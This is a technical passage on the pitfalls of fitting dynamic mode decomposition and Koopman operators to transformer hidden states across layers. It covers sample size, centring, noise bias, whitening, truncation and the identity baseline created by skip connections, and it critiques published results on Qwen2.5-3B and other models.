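The non-zero eigenvalues of A = YX† are also those of the 36-by-36 matrix X†Y. This is a companion matrix, with ones just below the diagonal, the coefficients c₀ to c₃₅ in the last column and zeros elsewhere. The ones record that each state moves to the next, and the last column records where the final state lies. The eigenvalues are the roots of

λ³⁶ = c₀ + c₁λ + … + c₃₅λ³⁵.

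We can check this against the earlier hand calculation, where the states were (0, 4), (2, 2) and (3, 1). The third state equals −0.5 times the first plus 1.5 times the second. The equation λ² = −0.5 + 1.5λ has roots 1 and 0.5, which are the eigenvalues found before.

Now let every state be an independent random vector, so that there is no rule at all. Random vectors in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 1/√2048, or 0.022. The coefficients are close to these cosines, so they too have a typical size of 0.022, with random signs. The product of the 36 eigenvalues has absolute value |c₀|, and the geometric mean of their moduli is therefore about

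0.022^(1/36) ≈ 0.90.

The 36th root of almost any small number is close to 1. The geometric mean varies between draws because c₀ is random, but in nine draws out of ten it lies between 0.83 and 0.92.

If c₀ were the only non-zero coefficient, the eigenvalues would lie exactly 10 degrees apart on a circle. The other coefficients disturb this pattern only moderately. For normally distributed states, roughly 33 of the 36 eigenvalues have moduli between 0.85 and 0.95, and they spread around the whole circle. Under the usual interpretation, these eigenvalues represent slowly decaying oscillations with many different periods.

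For M transitions in d dimensions, the typical modulus is about d^(−1/(2M)), which gives 0.76 for 12 layers and 768 dimensions, and 0.95 for 80 layers and 8,192 dimensions. Components could therefore appear to decay more slowly in deeper networks when we compare single-prompt spectra across models, even if every state were noise.

The skip connection carries each hidden state forward, so real hidden states are not independent. A random walk imitates them more closely, with every layer adding an independent random vector about as long as the starting state. The polynomial then nearly factors into λ − 1 and a noise polynomial of degree 35, which gives one eigenvalue within a few hundredths of 1 and 35 others with moduli around 0.90. An analyst could easily describe this spectrum as one persistent component and many decaying ones, even though the layers only added random vectors.

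### What more prompts add

One prompt gives the fit data on at most 36 directions in state space, and the pseudoinverse sets A to zero on everything perpendicular to them. Each further prompt pooled into the fit can add up to 36 more. In Qwen2.5-3B, 57 prompts give 2,052 pairs, the first total above the state dimension of 2,048. The columns of X can be linearly independent until that point, but beyond it they must be dependent. An untruncated fit can then fail to match the pairs exactly, so its error becomes informative.

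A fit that passes the threshold can still have a much larger error on new data than on the data used to fit it. In the simplest statistical case, the pairs are independent, the states are normally distributed, and each successor has an unpredictable part with fixed variance. If the fit uses p directions and M pairs, its average squared error is 1 − p/M times that variance on the fitted data and (M − 1)/(M − p − 1) times that variance on new data. Kayal and Dashti used 100 prompts for each exam subject, or 3,600 pairs. With all 2,048 directions, the two factors would be 0.43 and 2.32, so the error on new prompts would be more than five times the error on the fitted ones.

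They avoided this by keeping only 100 directions, for which the factors are 0.97 and 1.03. They measured prediction error on the transitions they had fitted and reported no figure for held-out prompts. If the pairs were independent, this would understate the error by only a few per cent. Truncation matters even more in their reproducibility test, which fits each half of a subject's prompts separately. Fifty prompts give only 1,800 pairs, so without truncation the model could fit each half exactly.

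Adding prompts does not lengthen the path through the layers. A hundred prompts provide a hundred short paths through the same 36 layers, not one path of 3,600 steps. Tu and colleagues point out that the order of the columns does not matter to DMD, as long as X and Y keep the same order. Shuffling the 3,600 pairs, so that a transition from layer 30 might follow one from layer 3, would therefore not change the operator or its eigenvalues.

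Pooling worked well for Tu and colleagues in a wind-tunnel experiment on the turbulent wake behind a flat plate. Each run gave about 1,400 velocity fields, and a single run already showed peaks at the vortex-shedding frequency and two of its multiples. Combining five runs sharpened these peaks and revealed a fourth. The extra runs helped average out the turbulence that obscured a repeating motion present in every run, but it is unclear whether a transformer has a similar repeating pattern.

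### Counting independent samples

The error factors above assume independent pairs, but pairs of hidden states are far from independent. Tokens in one prompt share a context, adjacent layers of one token have similar states, and exam questions share a format. The columns of X can therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of independent pairs would.

Survey statisticians have a simple correction for averages over groups. Suppose that there are n prompts with m pairs each, and that any two values from the same prompt have correlation ρ. The average is then as precise as one over

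nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent values. The formula applies to DMD because A depends on the data only through averages of products, the matrices G and C of extended DMD. The value of ρ differs from entry to entry. With 100 prompts, 36 pairs each and ρ = 0.5, the 3,600 pairs are worth about 195 independent ones, and a rank of 100 no longer looks small beside that number.

Taking more tokens from the same prompts helps only up to a point. As m grows, the effective number approaches n/ρ, which is 200 in this example. Doubling the number of prompts doubles the effective number, so new prompts usually help more than extra tokens from old ones. The new prompts should also differ in content, since a hundred rewordings of one question still count as close to one sample.

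### How much rotation fits into 36 layers

Fluid data also often have more dimensions than snapshots, so an untruncated fit to the 120 snapshots of Colbrook's cylinder wake could have been exact. That analysis was convincing because the wake repeated its motion within the fitted window and Colbrook could test the forecast on later snapshots. A forecast beyond layer 36 of Qwen2.5-3B can't be tested this way because that is the model's last layer.

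Having few layers also makes it harder to distinguish rotations within one trajectory. Two components that turn by different angles at each layer separate by a full turn over 36 layers only if those angles differ by at least 2π/36, or 10 degrees. Below roughly this threshold, noisy data make it hard to tell two rotations from one rotation with a changing amplitude, although DMD can separate closer angles if the data are nearly free of noise. If an analyst splits the network into blocks, the threshold rises to about 51 degrees for a block of seven layers.

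A single slow rotation raises a similar problem. A component that turns by 1 degree per layer covers only 36 degrees from input to output. The coordinate that starts at zero follows the sine of this angle, rising to 0.59 and never departing from a straight line by more than 3 per cent of that rise. With ordinary noise, such a rotation looks the same as a steady drift. Recording the residual stream twice per layer, as Fernando and Guitchounts did, doubles the number of steps but halves the rotation in each, so the total is still 36 degrees.

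If many prompts cover the relevant directions, they can determine the entries of a fitted matrix precisely, and hence its angles, even from a single layer transition. An angle of 1 degree may then be a well-measured property of that matrix, but it does not show that anything oscillates through depth, since a full cycle would need 360 layers.

### Delay embedding and its cost

Sometimes the recorded state lacks information that earlier states contain. Tu and colleagues illustrate this with a standing wave, a fixed pattern q whose size oscillates, so that the state at step k is cos(kθ)·q. All states lie along one direction, so DMD finds only one eigenvalue, which is real because the data are real. A least-squares fit over complete cycles gives cos θ. If θ is 30 degrees, the eigenvalue is 0.87, which an analyst would read as decay of 13 per cent per step even though the oscillation is undamped.

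Stacking each state on top of the next repairs this. The size of the wave obeys

cos((k+2)θ) = 2 cos θ · cos((k+1)θ) − cos(kθ),

so two successive states determine the third, and DMD on the stacked vectors finds the correct frequency. This is delay embedding, and higher-order DMD applies the same idea with s successive states in each stack. Joshi and colleagues use it along the token sequence, where the shortest inputs have only 15 tokens.

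Delay embedding across layers reduces the already small number of pairs available for fitting. Stacking s consecutive states turns the 37 states of one token in Qwen2.5-3B into 37 − s pairs of stacked vectors. With s = 10, there are 27 pairs and each vector has 20,480 entries, so exact interpolation becomes even easier. The method also assumes that the same rule links each run of ten states to the next state, wherever the run starts.

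Stacking can also make the error misleadingly small. Nine of the ten states in each successor stack already appear in the input stack. If all states are equally long, a map that copies those nine and predicts zero for the new one explains 90 per cent of the squared length. Only the error on the newest state tests the prediction. For a transformer, the other tokens at the same layer are usually a better source of the missing information, because attention uses them to compute the next layer.

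### What the convergence theorems promise

*On Convergence of Extended Dynamic Mode Decomposition to the Koopman Operator* (Korda and Mezić, 2017) gives the main convergence result for extended DMD, which involves two separate limits. Papers that cite extended DMD's convergence guarantees can give the impression that enough data will reveal the Koopman operator.

The first limit keeps the dictionary of N functions fixed and increases the number of samples M. If the samples are independent, the fitted matrix converges with probability one to the projection of the Koopman operator onto those N functions, and its eigenvalues converge to those of the projection. The second limit increases N. The projections then converge to the Koopman operator when applied to any given function, and forecasts over a fixed number of steps converge to the true values. The guarantee for eigenvalues is weaker. If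 eigenvalues of the projections accumulate at some point, that point is an eigenvalue of the Koopman operator provided that the corresponding eigenfunctions do not converge weakly to zero, which can happen if they oscillate ever faster, even without shrinking.

Only the first limit applies to ordinary DMD on Qwen2.5-3B, because the dictionary is fixed at the 2,048 coordinates. More prompts give a more precise estimate of the best linear map, but they don't bring that map any closer to the Koopman operator. A single prompt doesn't meet the conditions for even the first limit. The proof needs an invertible matrix G, which requires at least as many samples as functions, and one prompt provides 36 samples for 2,048 functions.

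Enlarging the dictionary quickly becomes impractical. Adding a constant and all squares and products of two coordinates gives about 2.1 million functions, which require at least as many samples. Kernel DMD avoids listing the functions by using one similarity function centred on each sample, so the number of functions N equals the number of samples M. For that case, Korda and Mezić prove only a much weaker convergence, along a subsequence, and require all samples to come from one trajectory.

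Kayal and Dashti tried kernel DMD on five subjects. Its best relative error was 0.64, compared with 0.19 for the linear fit, and they concluded that a linear operator suffices. This is weak evidence for linearity. A wide kernel can closely approximate a linear map, yet the error generally rose as they widened the kernel, reaching 11.83 at the widest setting without whitening. The errors therefore more likely reflect numerical problems or poor tuning than the absence of nonlinear structure.

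More recent theorems bound the error for a finite number of samples, M. *Finite-Data Error Bounds for Approximating the Koopman Operator* (Fassler, Morris and colleagues, 2026) proves that the error falls in proportion to 1/√M for a fixed dictionary, and faster in some structured settings. At the basic rate, halving the error takes four times as many independent samples. The results also cover systems with random transitions. This suits an analysis of a single token, whose next state is partly unpredictable because its context isn't recorded. *Variance representations and convergence rates for data-driven approximations of Koopman operators* (Philipp, Schaller and colleagues, 2024) derives exponential rates for independent samples. These are compatible with the 1/√M rate because the typical error of an average can shrink as 1/√M while the probability of exceeding a fixed error shrinks exponentially.

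Several theorems also allow samples from one long trajectory, but a prompt's path through the layers does not meet their conditions. *Finite-data error bounds for Koopman-based prediction and control* (2021) assumes an ergodic system, one whose long-run averages match its averages over the whole state space. According to *An overview of Koopman-based control* (2025), the first finite-data bound for deterministic systems also needed a long enough trajectory. *Learning Ergodic Dynamical Systems from a Finite Trajectory* (2026) separates the error due to a limited set of functions from the error due to limited data. Dependence between successive samples affects the data error, and the bound relies on the starting point's influence decaying exponentially. A prompt's path through a transformer ends after a few dozen steps, and the skip connection helps to preserve its starting point. The relevant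 theorems are therefore those for independent samples, applied at a fixed layer with each prompt as a sample.

### Checks on the sample

The first check is to hold out whole prompts, with all their tokens and layers. Splitting individual pairs at random puts tokens from the same prompt on both sides and makes the test error too low. Prompts built from the same template or passage should stay together for the same reason. It also helps to repeat the fit with 25, 50, 100 and 200 prompts and plot the error on the training and held-out sets. If the held-out error is still falling or the eigenvalues are still changing at the largest size, the sample is too small.

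Leave-one-layer-out refits test how much a pooled spectrum depends on particular transitions. The analyst removes one transition from every prompt, refits the operator and compares the eigenvalues. In the noise example with one prompt, removing any transition except the first or last lowers the geometric mean modulus from about 0.90 to about 0.80, because the chain of states breaks in two. The refitted operator fits the other 35 transitions exactly, but its squared error on the missing one is about 1.02 times the squared length of the state. If all layers shared one rule and the prompts covered the relevant directions, removing a layer would change little.

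Bootstrap intervals show how much the eigenvalues depend on the choice of prompts. From a sample of 100 prompts, the analyst draws 100 with replacement, refits the operator and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. Resampling individual tokens would treat correlated pairs as independent and make the intervals too narrow. Even a one-dimensional system can need such an interval. Tu and colleagues applied DMD to a noisy process with a true eigenvalue of 0.5 and obtained 0.55. With only 36 pairs, the standard error for that process would be about 0.14, so estimates of 0.3 or 0.7 would not be surprising.

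A bootstrap sample of 100 prompts contains only about 63 distinct prompts, which give about 2,280 distinct pairs in Qwen2.5-3B. An untruncated fit in 2,048 dimensions would then be close to interpolation again, and its eigenvalues could vary far more than those of the original fit. Estimates from half the prompts also vary more than the full-sample estimate. If errors shrink at the usual 1/√M rate, the difference between two half-sample estimates is typically about twice the full-sample standard error. Dhor and Chen's noise floor is such a difference, so it is a fairly cautious yardstick.

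Eigenvalues have no fixed labels, so the analyst must also match those in each refit to those in the original fit. Choosing the nearest eigenvalue is risky when the spectrum is crowded. For example, 36 noise eigenvalues spaced evenly on a circle of radius 0.90 are about 0.16 apart, so every point on the circle is within about 0.08 of one of them, and a match at that distance is not evidence of stability. Matching the modes as well as the eigenvalues is safer. Every refit should also repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of directions to keep.

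## Preparing the data: centring, scaling, averaging and truncation

Before fitting an operator, analysts often centre the hidden states, rescale them, average them over tokens or drop the weakest directions. These steps can change the eigenvalues considerably, and centring can even determine all of them in advance. The three states from the earlier hand calculation, (0, 4), (2, 2) and (3, 1), show most of these effects. Without preparation, the operator fitted to them has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5.

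### How subtracting the mean can erase the data

Centring the data, by subtracting its mean, can reveal changes in the state that a large constant part would hide. But Chen, Tu and Rowley (2012), in *Variants of Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, proved that it can also reduce DMD exactly to a discrete Fourier transform, which describes every sequence with the same fixed set of frequencies.

The proof is short. Let x(0), …, x(36) be the 37 layer states of one token in Qwen2.5-3B, after subtracting their mean from each. The centred states add up to zero, so

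x(36) = −x(0) − x(1) − … − x(35).

All the coefficients that express the last state in terms of the others are therefore −1, and the DMD eigenvalues are the roots of

λ³⁶ + λ³⁵ + … + λ + 1 = 0.

Multiplying by λ − 1 turns this into λ³⁷ = 1. The eigenvalues are the 37th roots of unity other than 1, which lie exactly on the unit circle, 9.7 degrees apart. They depend only on the number of layers, so a trained network, an untrained one and a table of random numbers would all give the same 36 values. An analyst could read these as 18 undamped rotations with periods between 2 and 37 layers.

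The argument requires the coefficients to be unique, which is true if the first 36 centred states are linearly independent, and they nearly always are. If they are dependent, several sets of coefficients reproduce the last state, and the pseudoinverse picks the smallest. That set consists entirely of −1s exactly when the vector of ones is perpendicular to every set of coefficients that combines the first 36 centred states into zero (Seenivasaharagavan, Korda and colleagues, 2021, *Mean Subtraction and Mode Selection in Dynamic Mode Decomposition*).

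They also show when this problem occurs if the measurements evolve exactly linearly and the trajectory contains r distinct eigenvalues. Mean subtraction always gives the Fourier spectrum when there are fewer than r transitions, and never does when there are more than r. Eigenvalues at the roots of unity therefore suggest that the trajectory is too short. Some researchers have nevertheless welcomed the effect because it keeps the eigenvalues on the unit circle.

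### Centring with an affine term

Hirsh, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Centering Data Improves the Dynamic Mode Decomposition*, recommend centring differently, by subtracting the mean of the inputs from X and the mean of the successors from Y. They prove that this is equivalent to fitting y = Ax + b, where b is a constant vector.

In the three-state example, subtracting the mean of all three states gives a single non-zero eigenvalue of −0.04, which is unrelated to the system. Subtracting separate means gives 0.5, the correct rate at which the state approaches its limit. Subtracting the limit itself, (4, 0), also gives 0.5, consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that subtracting an equilibrium generally preserves the spectrum. A transformer has no obvious equilibrium to subtract, because it stops after its last layer.

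Leaving out the affine term can be just as misleading. Suppose one coordinate averages 10 at both layers and has variance 1 at the input, and the layer halves every deviation from the average. Least squares without centring estimates the multiplier as 100.5/101, or about 0.995, because it mostly fits the average. Subtracting each layer's own mean before fitting gives the correct value of 0.5.

Hirsh and colleagues argue that centred DMD is not a Fourier transform, because the centred states of a linear system with a fixed point are always linearly dependent. Seenivasaharagavan and colleagues give counterexamples in which the states are dependent but the Fourier spectrum still appears. The dispute hardly matters for a single prompt, because its states are almost never dependent in this way.

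Subtracting separate means doesn't make a single prompt informative either. With 36 pairs, the affine fit maps each update exactly to the next, so it is equivalent to DMD on the updates. If the states are independent random vectors in many dimensions, the moduli of the 35 eigenvalues have a geometric mean of about 0.90, and the spectrum looks much like the one uncentred DMD gives for noise.

For a per-layer operator, the columns of X are different prompts, so the Fourier problem does not arise and subtracting separate means is a sensible default. For a pooled operator, using one affine term for all layers keeps the average path through depth in the data, while using one per layer removes it and leaves only the differences between prompts. Subtracting each prompt's own mean over its layers is riskier because it also biases estimates of near-identity maps downwards.

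### How noise shrinks eigenvalues

Least squares treats the inputs as exact and assigns all the error to the successors. If the inputs contain errors too, the eigenvalues shrink. Let x be the true value of a component, with mean zero and variance V, and let the recorded value be x + e, where e is an independent error with variance N. The true successor is λx, recorded with a fresh error. The covariance between the two recorded values is λV, but the recorded input has variance V + N, so the estimate approaches

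λ · V / (V + N).

If the noise variance is 5 per cent of the signal variance, DMD estimates a true eigenvalue of 1 as 1/1.05, or 0.952. Over 32 layers this compounds to 0.21, so a component that persists unchanged would appear to lose almost four-fifths of its size.

More data doesn't remove this bias. Askham and Kutz (2017), in *Variable projection methods for an optimized dynamic mode decomposition*, cite a rule that, with white measurement noise, the bias dominates the error of DMD once √m times the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds √n, where m is the number of snapshots and n the dimension. For 3,600 snapshots in 2,048 dimensions, the threshold is a signal-to-noise ratio of only about 0.75.

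The bias affects weak components most. If the noise variance is 0.05 in every direction, a component with signal variance 1 keeps 95 per cent of its eigenvalue, but one with signal variance 0.1 keeps only 67 per cent. The angles of complex eigenvalues are less affected. When both directions of a rotating plane have the same signal and noise variance, the bias multiplies the eigenvalue by a positive number, which leaves its angle unchanged. *Characterizing and correcting for the effect of sensor noise* (Dawson et al., 2015) similarly reports that noise mainly distorts the growth and decay rates of low-amplitude modes and has comparatively little effect on frequencies.

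Noise shrinks estimated eigenvalues more when the dictionary is nonlinear. If x and its error are normally distributed, the shrinkage factor for x² is the square of the factor for x. At 5 per cent noise, a squared feature that persists perfectly would have an estimated eigenvalue of 0.907 rather than 1.

### Corrections, and what counts as noise in a network

One way to correct the bias caused by noise is to subtract the noise's contribution from the input covariance, if its variance is known. Dawson and colleagues found that this almost eliminated the bias. Forward-backward DMD instead fits one operator, A_f, from inputs to successors and another, A_b, from successors to inputs, then combines them as the matrix square root of A_f A_b⁻¹. If noise shrinks both fits equally, the shrinkage cancels.

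Total least squares allows for errors in both X and Y. *On-the-fly algorithm for Dynamic Mode Decomposition using Incremental Singular Value Decomposition* (2017) describes a procedure that stacks X on top of Y, takes a singular value decomposition of the stack and keeps the r strongest patterns across snapshots. Projecting both X and Y onto those patterns removes part of the noise before ordinary DMD is applied. Hemati and colleagues (2015), in *De-Biasing the Dynamic Mode Decomposition for Applied Koopman Spectral Analysis*, note that the problem this solves arises when there are more snapshots than dimensions, and warn that total least squares can be less stable than ordinary least squares.

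These methods assume measurement error, but an analyst records hidden states exactly, apart from rounding. The nearest equivalent in a transformer is temporary content, which one layer writes and the next erases. Suppose a feature with variance 1 persists through every layer, and each layer adds temporary content with variance 0.05 to the same coordinate. If that content depends on other tokens or on directions the analyst has discarded, the fit cannot separate it from the feature. The one-layer eigenvalue is then 0.952 instead of 1, just as with sensor noise.

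Fitting a map directly across several layers can reveal this. If the component really decays by a factor of 0.952 per layer, a map fitted from layer 0 to layer 32 will have a coefficient of about 0.21. If the feature persists and only the temporary content changes, the coefficient will still be 0.952, because the input contains the same proportion of irrelevant variation.

Unobserved context often affects only the successor, in which case no correction is needed. Suppose y = 0.5x + r, where r comes from other tokens and is uncorrelated with x, and x and y both have variance 1. Ordinary least squares correctly gives 0.5. Forward-backward DMD gives 1, because in one dimension it returns the ratio of the two standard deviations, regardless of how well x predicts y. Total least squares also gives 1. Either correction would make a component that halves at each layer appear to persist indefinitely.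 Ordinary least squares is therefore the better default for transformers, and the corrected versions are useful mainly for showing how much the result depends on the assumption about noise.

### Unit length and very large activations

Analysts often scale every state to length 1 so that late layers don't dominate a pooled fit. This removes growth in length from the data. If a layer multiplies every state by 1.05, scaling changes the eigenvalues from 1.05 to 1.

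The effect on the rest of the spectrum is harder to predict, because dividing each state by its own length is nonlinear. In the three-state example, this scaling replaces the real eigenvalues 1 and 0.5 with the complex pair 0.67 ± 0.43i, which has modulus 0.80 and an angle of 32 degrees. An analyst would therefore report a decaying rotation that is not present in the original system.

The fitted matrix can have eigenvalues outside the unit circle even when every state has unit length, although Jacobs and colleagues cite unit length to explain why theirs lie inside it. For example, if two unit vectors point 10 degrees above and below the horizontal axis, and a layer maps them to unit vectors 20 degrees above and below it, the fitted matrix has eigenvalues 0.95 and 1.97. The larger eigenvalue describes how the two states move apart.

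Dividing all states at a layer by one number, such as their typical length, is easier to undo. It multiplies that layer's eigenvalues by a known ratio, which the analyst can report, but which can be large enough to reverse an interpretation. For example, if the residual stream grows by a factor of 4.3 over ten equal steps, it grows by a factor of 1.157 per step. Scaling then changes an eigenvalue of 1.10 to 0.95, so a component that grows more slowly than the stream as a whole appears to decay.

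Very large activations cause two problems, the first of which comes from individual tokens. Least squares weights each pair by its squared size, so a token 100 times larger than the others counts as much as 10,000 of them. Suppose a layer multiplies 9,999 ordinary tokens by 0.9 and leaves one such large token unchanged. The fitted eigenvalue is then 0.95, halfway between 0.9 and 1. Refitting without the largest tokens, and without the first token of each prompt, would reveal this.

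Coordinates that are large for every token cause the second problem. Suppose that one coordinate out of 2,048 is always close to 1,000 and the others have mean zero and variance 1. That coordinate accounts for 99.8 per cent of the total squared length, so a model that predicts it correctly and predicts zero for the others would explain the same share of the uncentred variance. A rule that keeps enough directions to cover 99 per cent of that variance would keep only one.

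A large coordinate distorts truncation and any error measure that sums over all coordinates. It does not by itself distort an untruncated fit with enough data, because rescaling a coordinate in both X and Y leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. Kayal and Dashti compared their linear and kernel fits without normalising individual states, and their method has no centring step. Reporting the error for each coordinate separately, after centring, would show how far their 99 per cent figure depends on a few large values.

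### Whitening

Whitening rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation. Let W be an invertible matrix that does this for the inputs. If the analyst applies W to both sides, the fitted operator becomes

(WY)(WX)† = W A W⁻¹.

This formula holds when the inputs span the whole space, and also with fewer samples if W comes from the inputs' own covariance. The new matrix has the same eigenvalues as A, because whitening only changes the map's coordinates.

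Kim and colleagues whiten this way, using one matrix for both sides after subtracting separate means. They describe the resulting spectra as coordinate-invariant, but they also list whitening as a reason why their eigenvalue magnitudes differ from unwhitened ones. In an untruncated fit, the spectra are coordinate-invariant, so whitening alone cannot change the magnitudes. Any difference must come from another step, such as centring, truncation or the filter that removes unreliable eigenvalues.

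Some other quantities do depend on the coordinates. For example, the earlier matrix A₁, with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5), can more than double a vector's length in one step. If the second coordinate is measured in units a quarter as large, the 2 becomes 0.5 and the matrix shortens every nonzero vector. Both versions have 0.5 as their only eigenvalue. Measures of non-normality calculated after whitening therefore describe the whitened coordinates, not the residual stream.

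If the inputs and their successors are whitened with separate matrices, the singular values of the result are correlations between combinations of inputs and combinations of successors. None can exceed 1, so no eigenvalue can lie outside the unit circle. A layer that doubles every state would have all its eigenvalues at 1 instead of 2. In the uncentred three-state example, separate whitening gives eigenvalues of 0.87 ± 0.50i, a rotation with no growth or decay.

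Full whitening leaves all directions with almost the same variance, so truncation has no clear set of "largest" ones to keep. Kim and colleagues add 0.00001 to the variances before whitening, so a direction with an original variance of 1 ends up at 0.99999 and one with 0.01 at 0.999. By default, they extract 32 eigenvalues with a randomised method. If truncation comes after whitening, such a method can hardly separate these directions, so the ones it selects may vary with the random seed. Truncating before whitening avoids this problem.

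Kayal and Dashti apply a milder form of whitening, which replaces each singular value with its square root. This keeps the order of the directions, so truncation still keeps the same ones. Their statement that whitening leaves the linear fit unchanged is therefore correct even at rank 100.

### Averaging over tokens and prompts

Averaging tokens before fitting makes the state smaller and smoother, but the fit then describes only what the tokens have in common. Suppose each token has a shared component that persists unchanged and an individual component that halves at each layer, both with variance 1 and both recorded in the same coordinate. A fit to single tokens correctly gives an eigenvalue of 0.75. A fit to averages of 256 tokens correctly gives 0.998, because averaging almost removes the individual components.

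Averaging over tokens can also erase the differences between them. If half of the tokens have a value of +1 along some direction and the other half have −1, the average is zero, and DMD on the averaged data cannot detect anything the network does along that direction. The average at one layer also does not determine the average at the next, because attention and the feed-forward network respond to individual tokens.

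Another drawback of averaging over prompts at each layer is that it reduces even 100 prompts to a single trajectory, which DMD can again fit exactly. Pooling the prompts as separate samples preserves the variation between them.

### Choosing the rank

Truncation generally changes the eigenvalues even when it removes no noise. In the coordinates that DMD uses, the rank-r matrix is the upper-left r-by-r block of the matrix for any higher rank. This block usually has different eigenvalues from the larger matrix because it leaves out the entries that couple the retained directions to the discarded ones.

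The earlier rotation matrix, with rows (0.8, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.8), is an example. If the data vary more along the first coordinate and the analyst keeps only that one, a single real eigenvalue of 0.8 replaces the complex pair of modulus 0.89, so the rotation disappears and the decay looks faster than it is.

Setting the rank too high is also a problem. Hirsh and colleagues point out that measurement noise almost always makes the input states linearly independent, so an untruncated fit returns as many modes as there are snapshots, even if the true system has far fewer. They recommend estimating the rank of the underlying signal from the singular values, which works best when those values drop sharply. If they don't, the analyst should show the spectrum and the held-out error over a range of ranks.

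Seenivasaharagavan and colleagues examine a different strategy of fitting as many modes as the data allow and then discarding those with a very small norm. They prove that the remaining eigenvalues are genuine if the measurements evolve linearly in a finite-dimensional space and there are enough snapshots and delays. This result can't be relied on for a single prompt, because the prompt's 36 transitions may be fewer than the number of eigenvalues involved.

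Kayal and Dashti describe their rank of 100 as an empirical choice. They varied the number of modes in their subject fingerprints from 1 to 100, but they selected these modes after the fit, so the comparison does not test the rank. With all 100 modes, the fingerprint does not depend on the eigenvectors, because they only recombine a fixed set of columns without changing the space those columns span. That version matched subjects to their official category 72 per cent of the time, the same as the version with the 50 strongest modes, so selecting the strongest modes did not improve this measure.

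Truncation can also affect measures of linearity. Kim and colleagues divide the error of the linear fit by the size of the update. For LLaMA-2 7B, this ratio rises from 0.45 in the early layers to 0.72 in the late ones, which they interpret as growing nonlinearity. They used 4 or 8 distinct prompts of at most 64 tokens, repeated to make 32 in total, which gives at most 512 distinct token states in 4,096 dimensions. Beyond the first layer, an untruncated fit to so few states would almost certainly be exact, with a ratio of zero. The reported values must therefore depend on truncation or some other restriction on the fit, and the trend could change at a different rank.

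### A sensitivity table to report

A published spectrum should come with results from other plausible ways of preparing the data. For each one, the analyst can report the leading eigenvalues, the share of eigenvalues with modulus near 1 and the error on held-out prompts. The values below come from the small examples above and leave out eigenvalues of zero.

| Choice | Versions to compare | Eigenvalues or coefficients in the examples |
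|---|---|---|
| Centring | None; trajectory mean; separate means | 1 and 0.5; −0.04; 0.5 |
| Temporary content | One-layer fit to the 32nd power; direct fit over 32 layers | 0.21; 0.952 |
| Noise correction | Ordinary least squares; total least squares | 0.5; 1 |
| Length | Original; unit length | 1 and 0.5; 0.67 ± 0.43i |
| Large tokens | Included; removed | 0.95; 0.90 |
| Whitening | One matrix; separate matrices | 1 and 0.5; 0.87 ± 0.50i |
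| Averaging | Single tokens; mean of 256 tokens | 0.75; 0.998 |
| Rank | 2; 1 | 1 and 0.5; 0.64 |

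## Separating what a layer does from what the skip connection carries

A layer's output contains its input, so copying the input already predicts the output well. This prediction is the identity baseline, and a fit that scores no better has captured only the skip connection.

### What copying the input achieves

Let x be the state entering a layer, u the update and y = x + u the next state. The identity baseline predicts that y equals x, so its error is u. If u is perpendicular to x and a quarter as long, the baseline explains 1/(1 + 1/16), or 94 per cent, of the squared length of y, and this rises to 99 per cent if u is a tenth as long.

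Eigenvalues near 1 have the same origin. Collect the updates in a matrix D = Y − X. If the input states span the whole space, the fitted operator is

A = YX† = (X + D)X† = I + B, where B = DX†.

B is the least-squares map from states to updates, and each eigenvalue of A equals 1 plus an eigenvalue of B. If B shrinks every vector to at most a fifth of its length, all the eigenvalues of A lie within 0.2 of 1.

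B can be zero even when the layer computes something. Suppose x is a single number with a standard normal distribution and the layer returns y = x + 0.1(x² − 1). The update, 0.1(x² − 1), is uncorrelated with x, so B is zero and the fitted eigenvalue is exactly 1. The variance of y is 1.02, and the linear fit explains 98 per cent of it. An analyst could report an almost linear layer with a perfectly persistent component, although the update has no linear part.

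A better score is the gain over identity:

gain = 1 − (squared error of the fit) / (squared error of the identity baseline).

In this example the gain is zero. A gain of 100 per cent means that the fit predicts every update exactly, and a negative gain means that copying the input would have predicted the output better.

### The near-linearity result for Qwen2.5-3B

Kayal and Dashti report the best-known recent evidence that the map from one layer's state to the next is nearly linear. Their rank-100 operators cover the 57 subjects in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. Given the true state at one layer, the operators predict the next state with an average error of 18.4 per cent of that next state's length. Averages for individual subjects range from 12.1 to 20.7 per cent.

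They also tested the identity baseline, which copies the input unchanged, on five of the subjects. Its mean error was 0.245, against 0.190 for the operator. Squaring both shows that the operator reduces squared error by about 40 per cent, though this is approximate because it squares averages over layers instead of averaging squares. The 99 per cent of variance explained between layers 3 and 33 gives a very different impression. If the reduction were also 40 per cent there, copying the input would by itself explain about 98.3 per cent of the variance.

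Kayal and Dashti give no identity baseline for each layer, so the operator's gain over that baseline in the interior layers is unknown. The four transitions with the worst fits, three at the input and one at the output, contribute nearly half of the operator's mean error. If the baseline's errors at those four matched the operator's, averaging about 0.77, the gain across the other 32 transitions would be about 57 per cent. If they averaged 1.1, the gain across the other 32 would be only about 27 per cent.

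The last transition needs a separate check because some software returns the final state after the model's closing normalisation step, which rescales the state but belongs to no layer. An analyst who records this normalised state will see a large change at the output even if the last layer does little.

Kayal and Dashti define variance explained as 1 minus the squared relative error, without subtracting a mean, so predicting the average state at a layer would earn some credit. They also measure errors on the prompts used to fit the operator, so overfitting improves the operator's score but not that of the identity baseline, which has nothing to fit. If the 3,600 pairs behind each operator were independent, its gain over the baseline would be only slightly smaller on new prompts, falling from about 40 to 36 per cent. With the 195 effective pairs from the earlier example, the same rough calculation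 makes the operator worse than the baseline.

Truncation has the opposite effect, because a rank-100 operator discards everything in the input outside 100 directions, whereas the identity baseline keeps all 2,048. Suppose a layer leaves the state unchanged, and the state has variance 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another. A rank-1 fit discards the weaker direction and loses 9 per cent of the variance, while the baseline makes no error. An untruncated linear map could therefore improve on the identity baseline by more than Kayal and Dashti's operator did.

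The baseline also changes how to interpret the kernel comparison, because even the best kernel has an error of 0.64, far above the 0.245 from copying the input. A Gaussian kernel has to reconstruct the whole state from similarities to stored samples, including the part that the skip connection passes on unchanged. Fitting the kernel to the update and then adding the input back would be a fairer test of whether nonlinear functions help.

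Kayal and Dashti found the same profile in all seven models they tested, with a median variance explained between 0.987 and 0.998. All seven have skip connections, so this agreement adds little evidence about what the layers compute. It also doesn't show whether the topic fingerprints are useful, which would need separate controls.

### Dividing the error by the update

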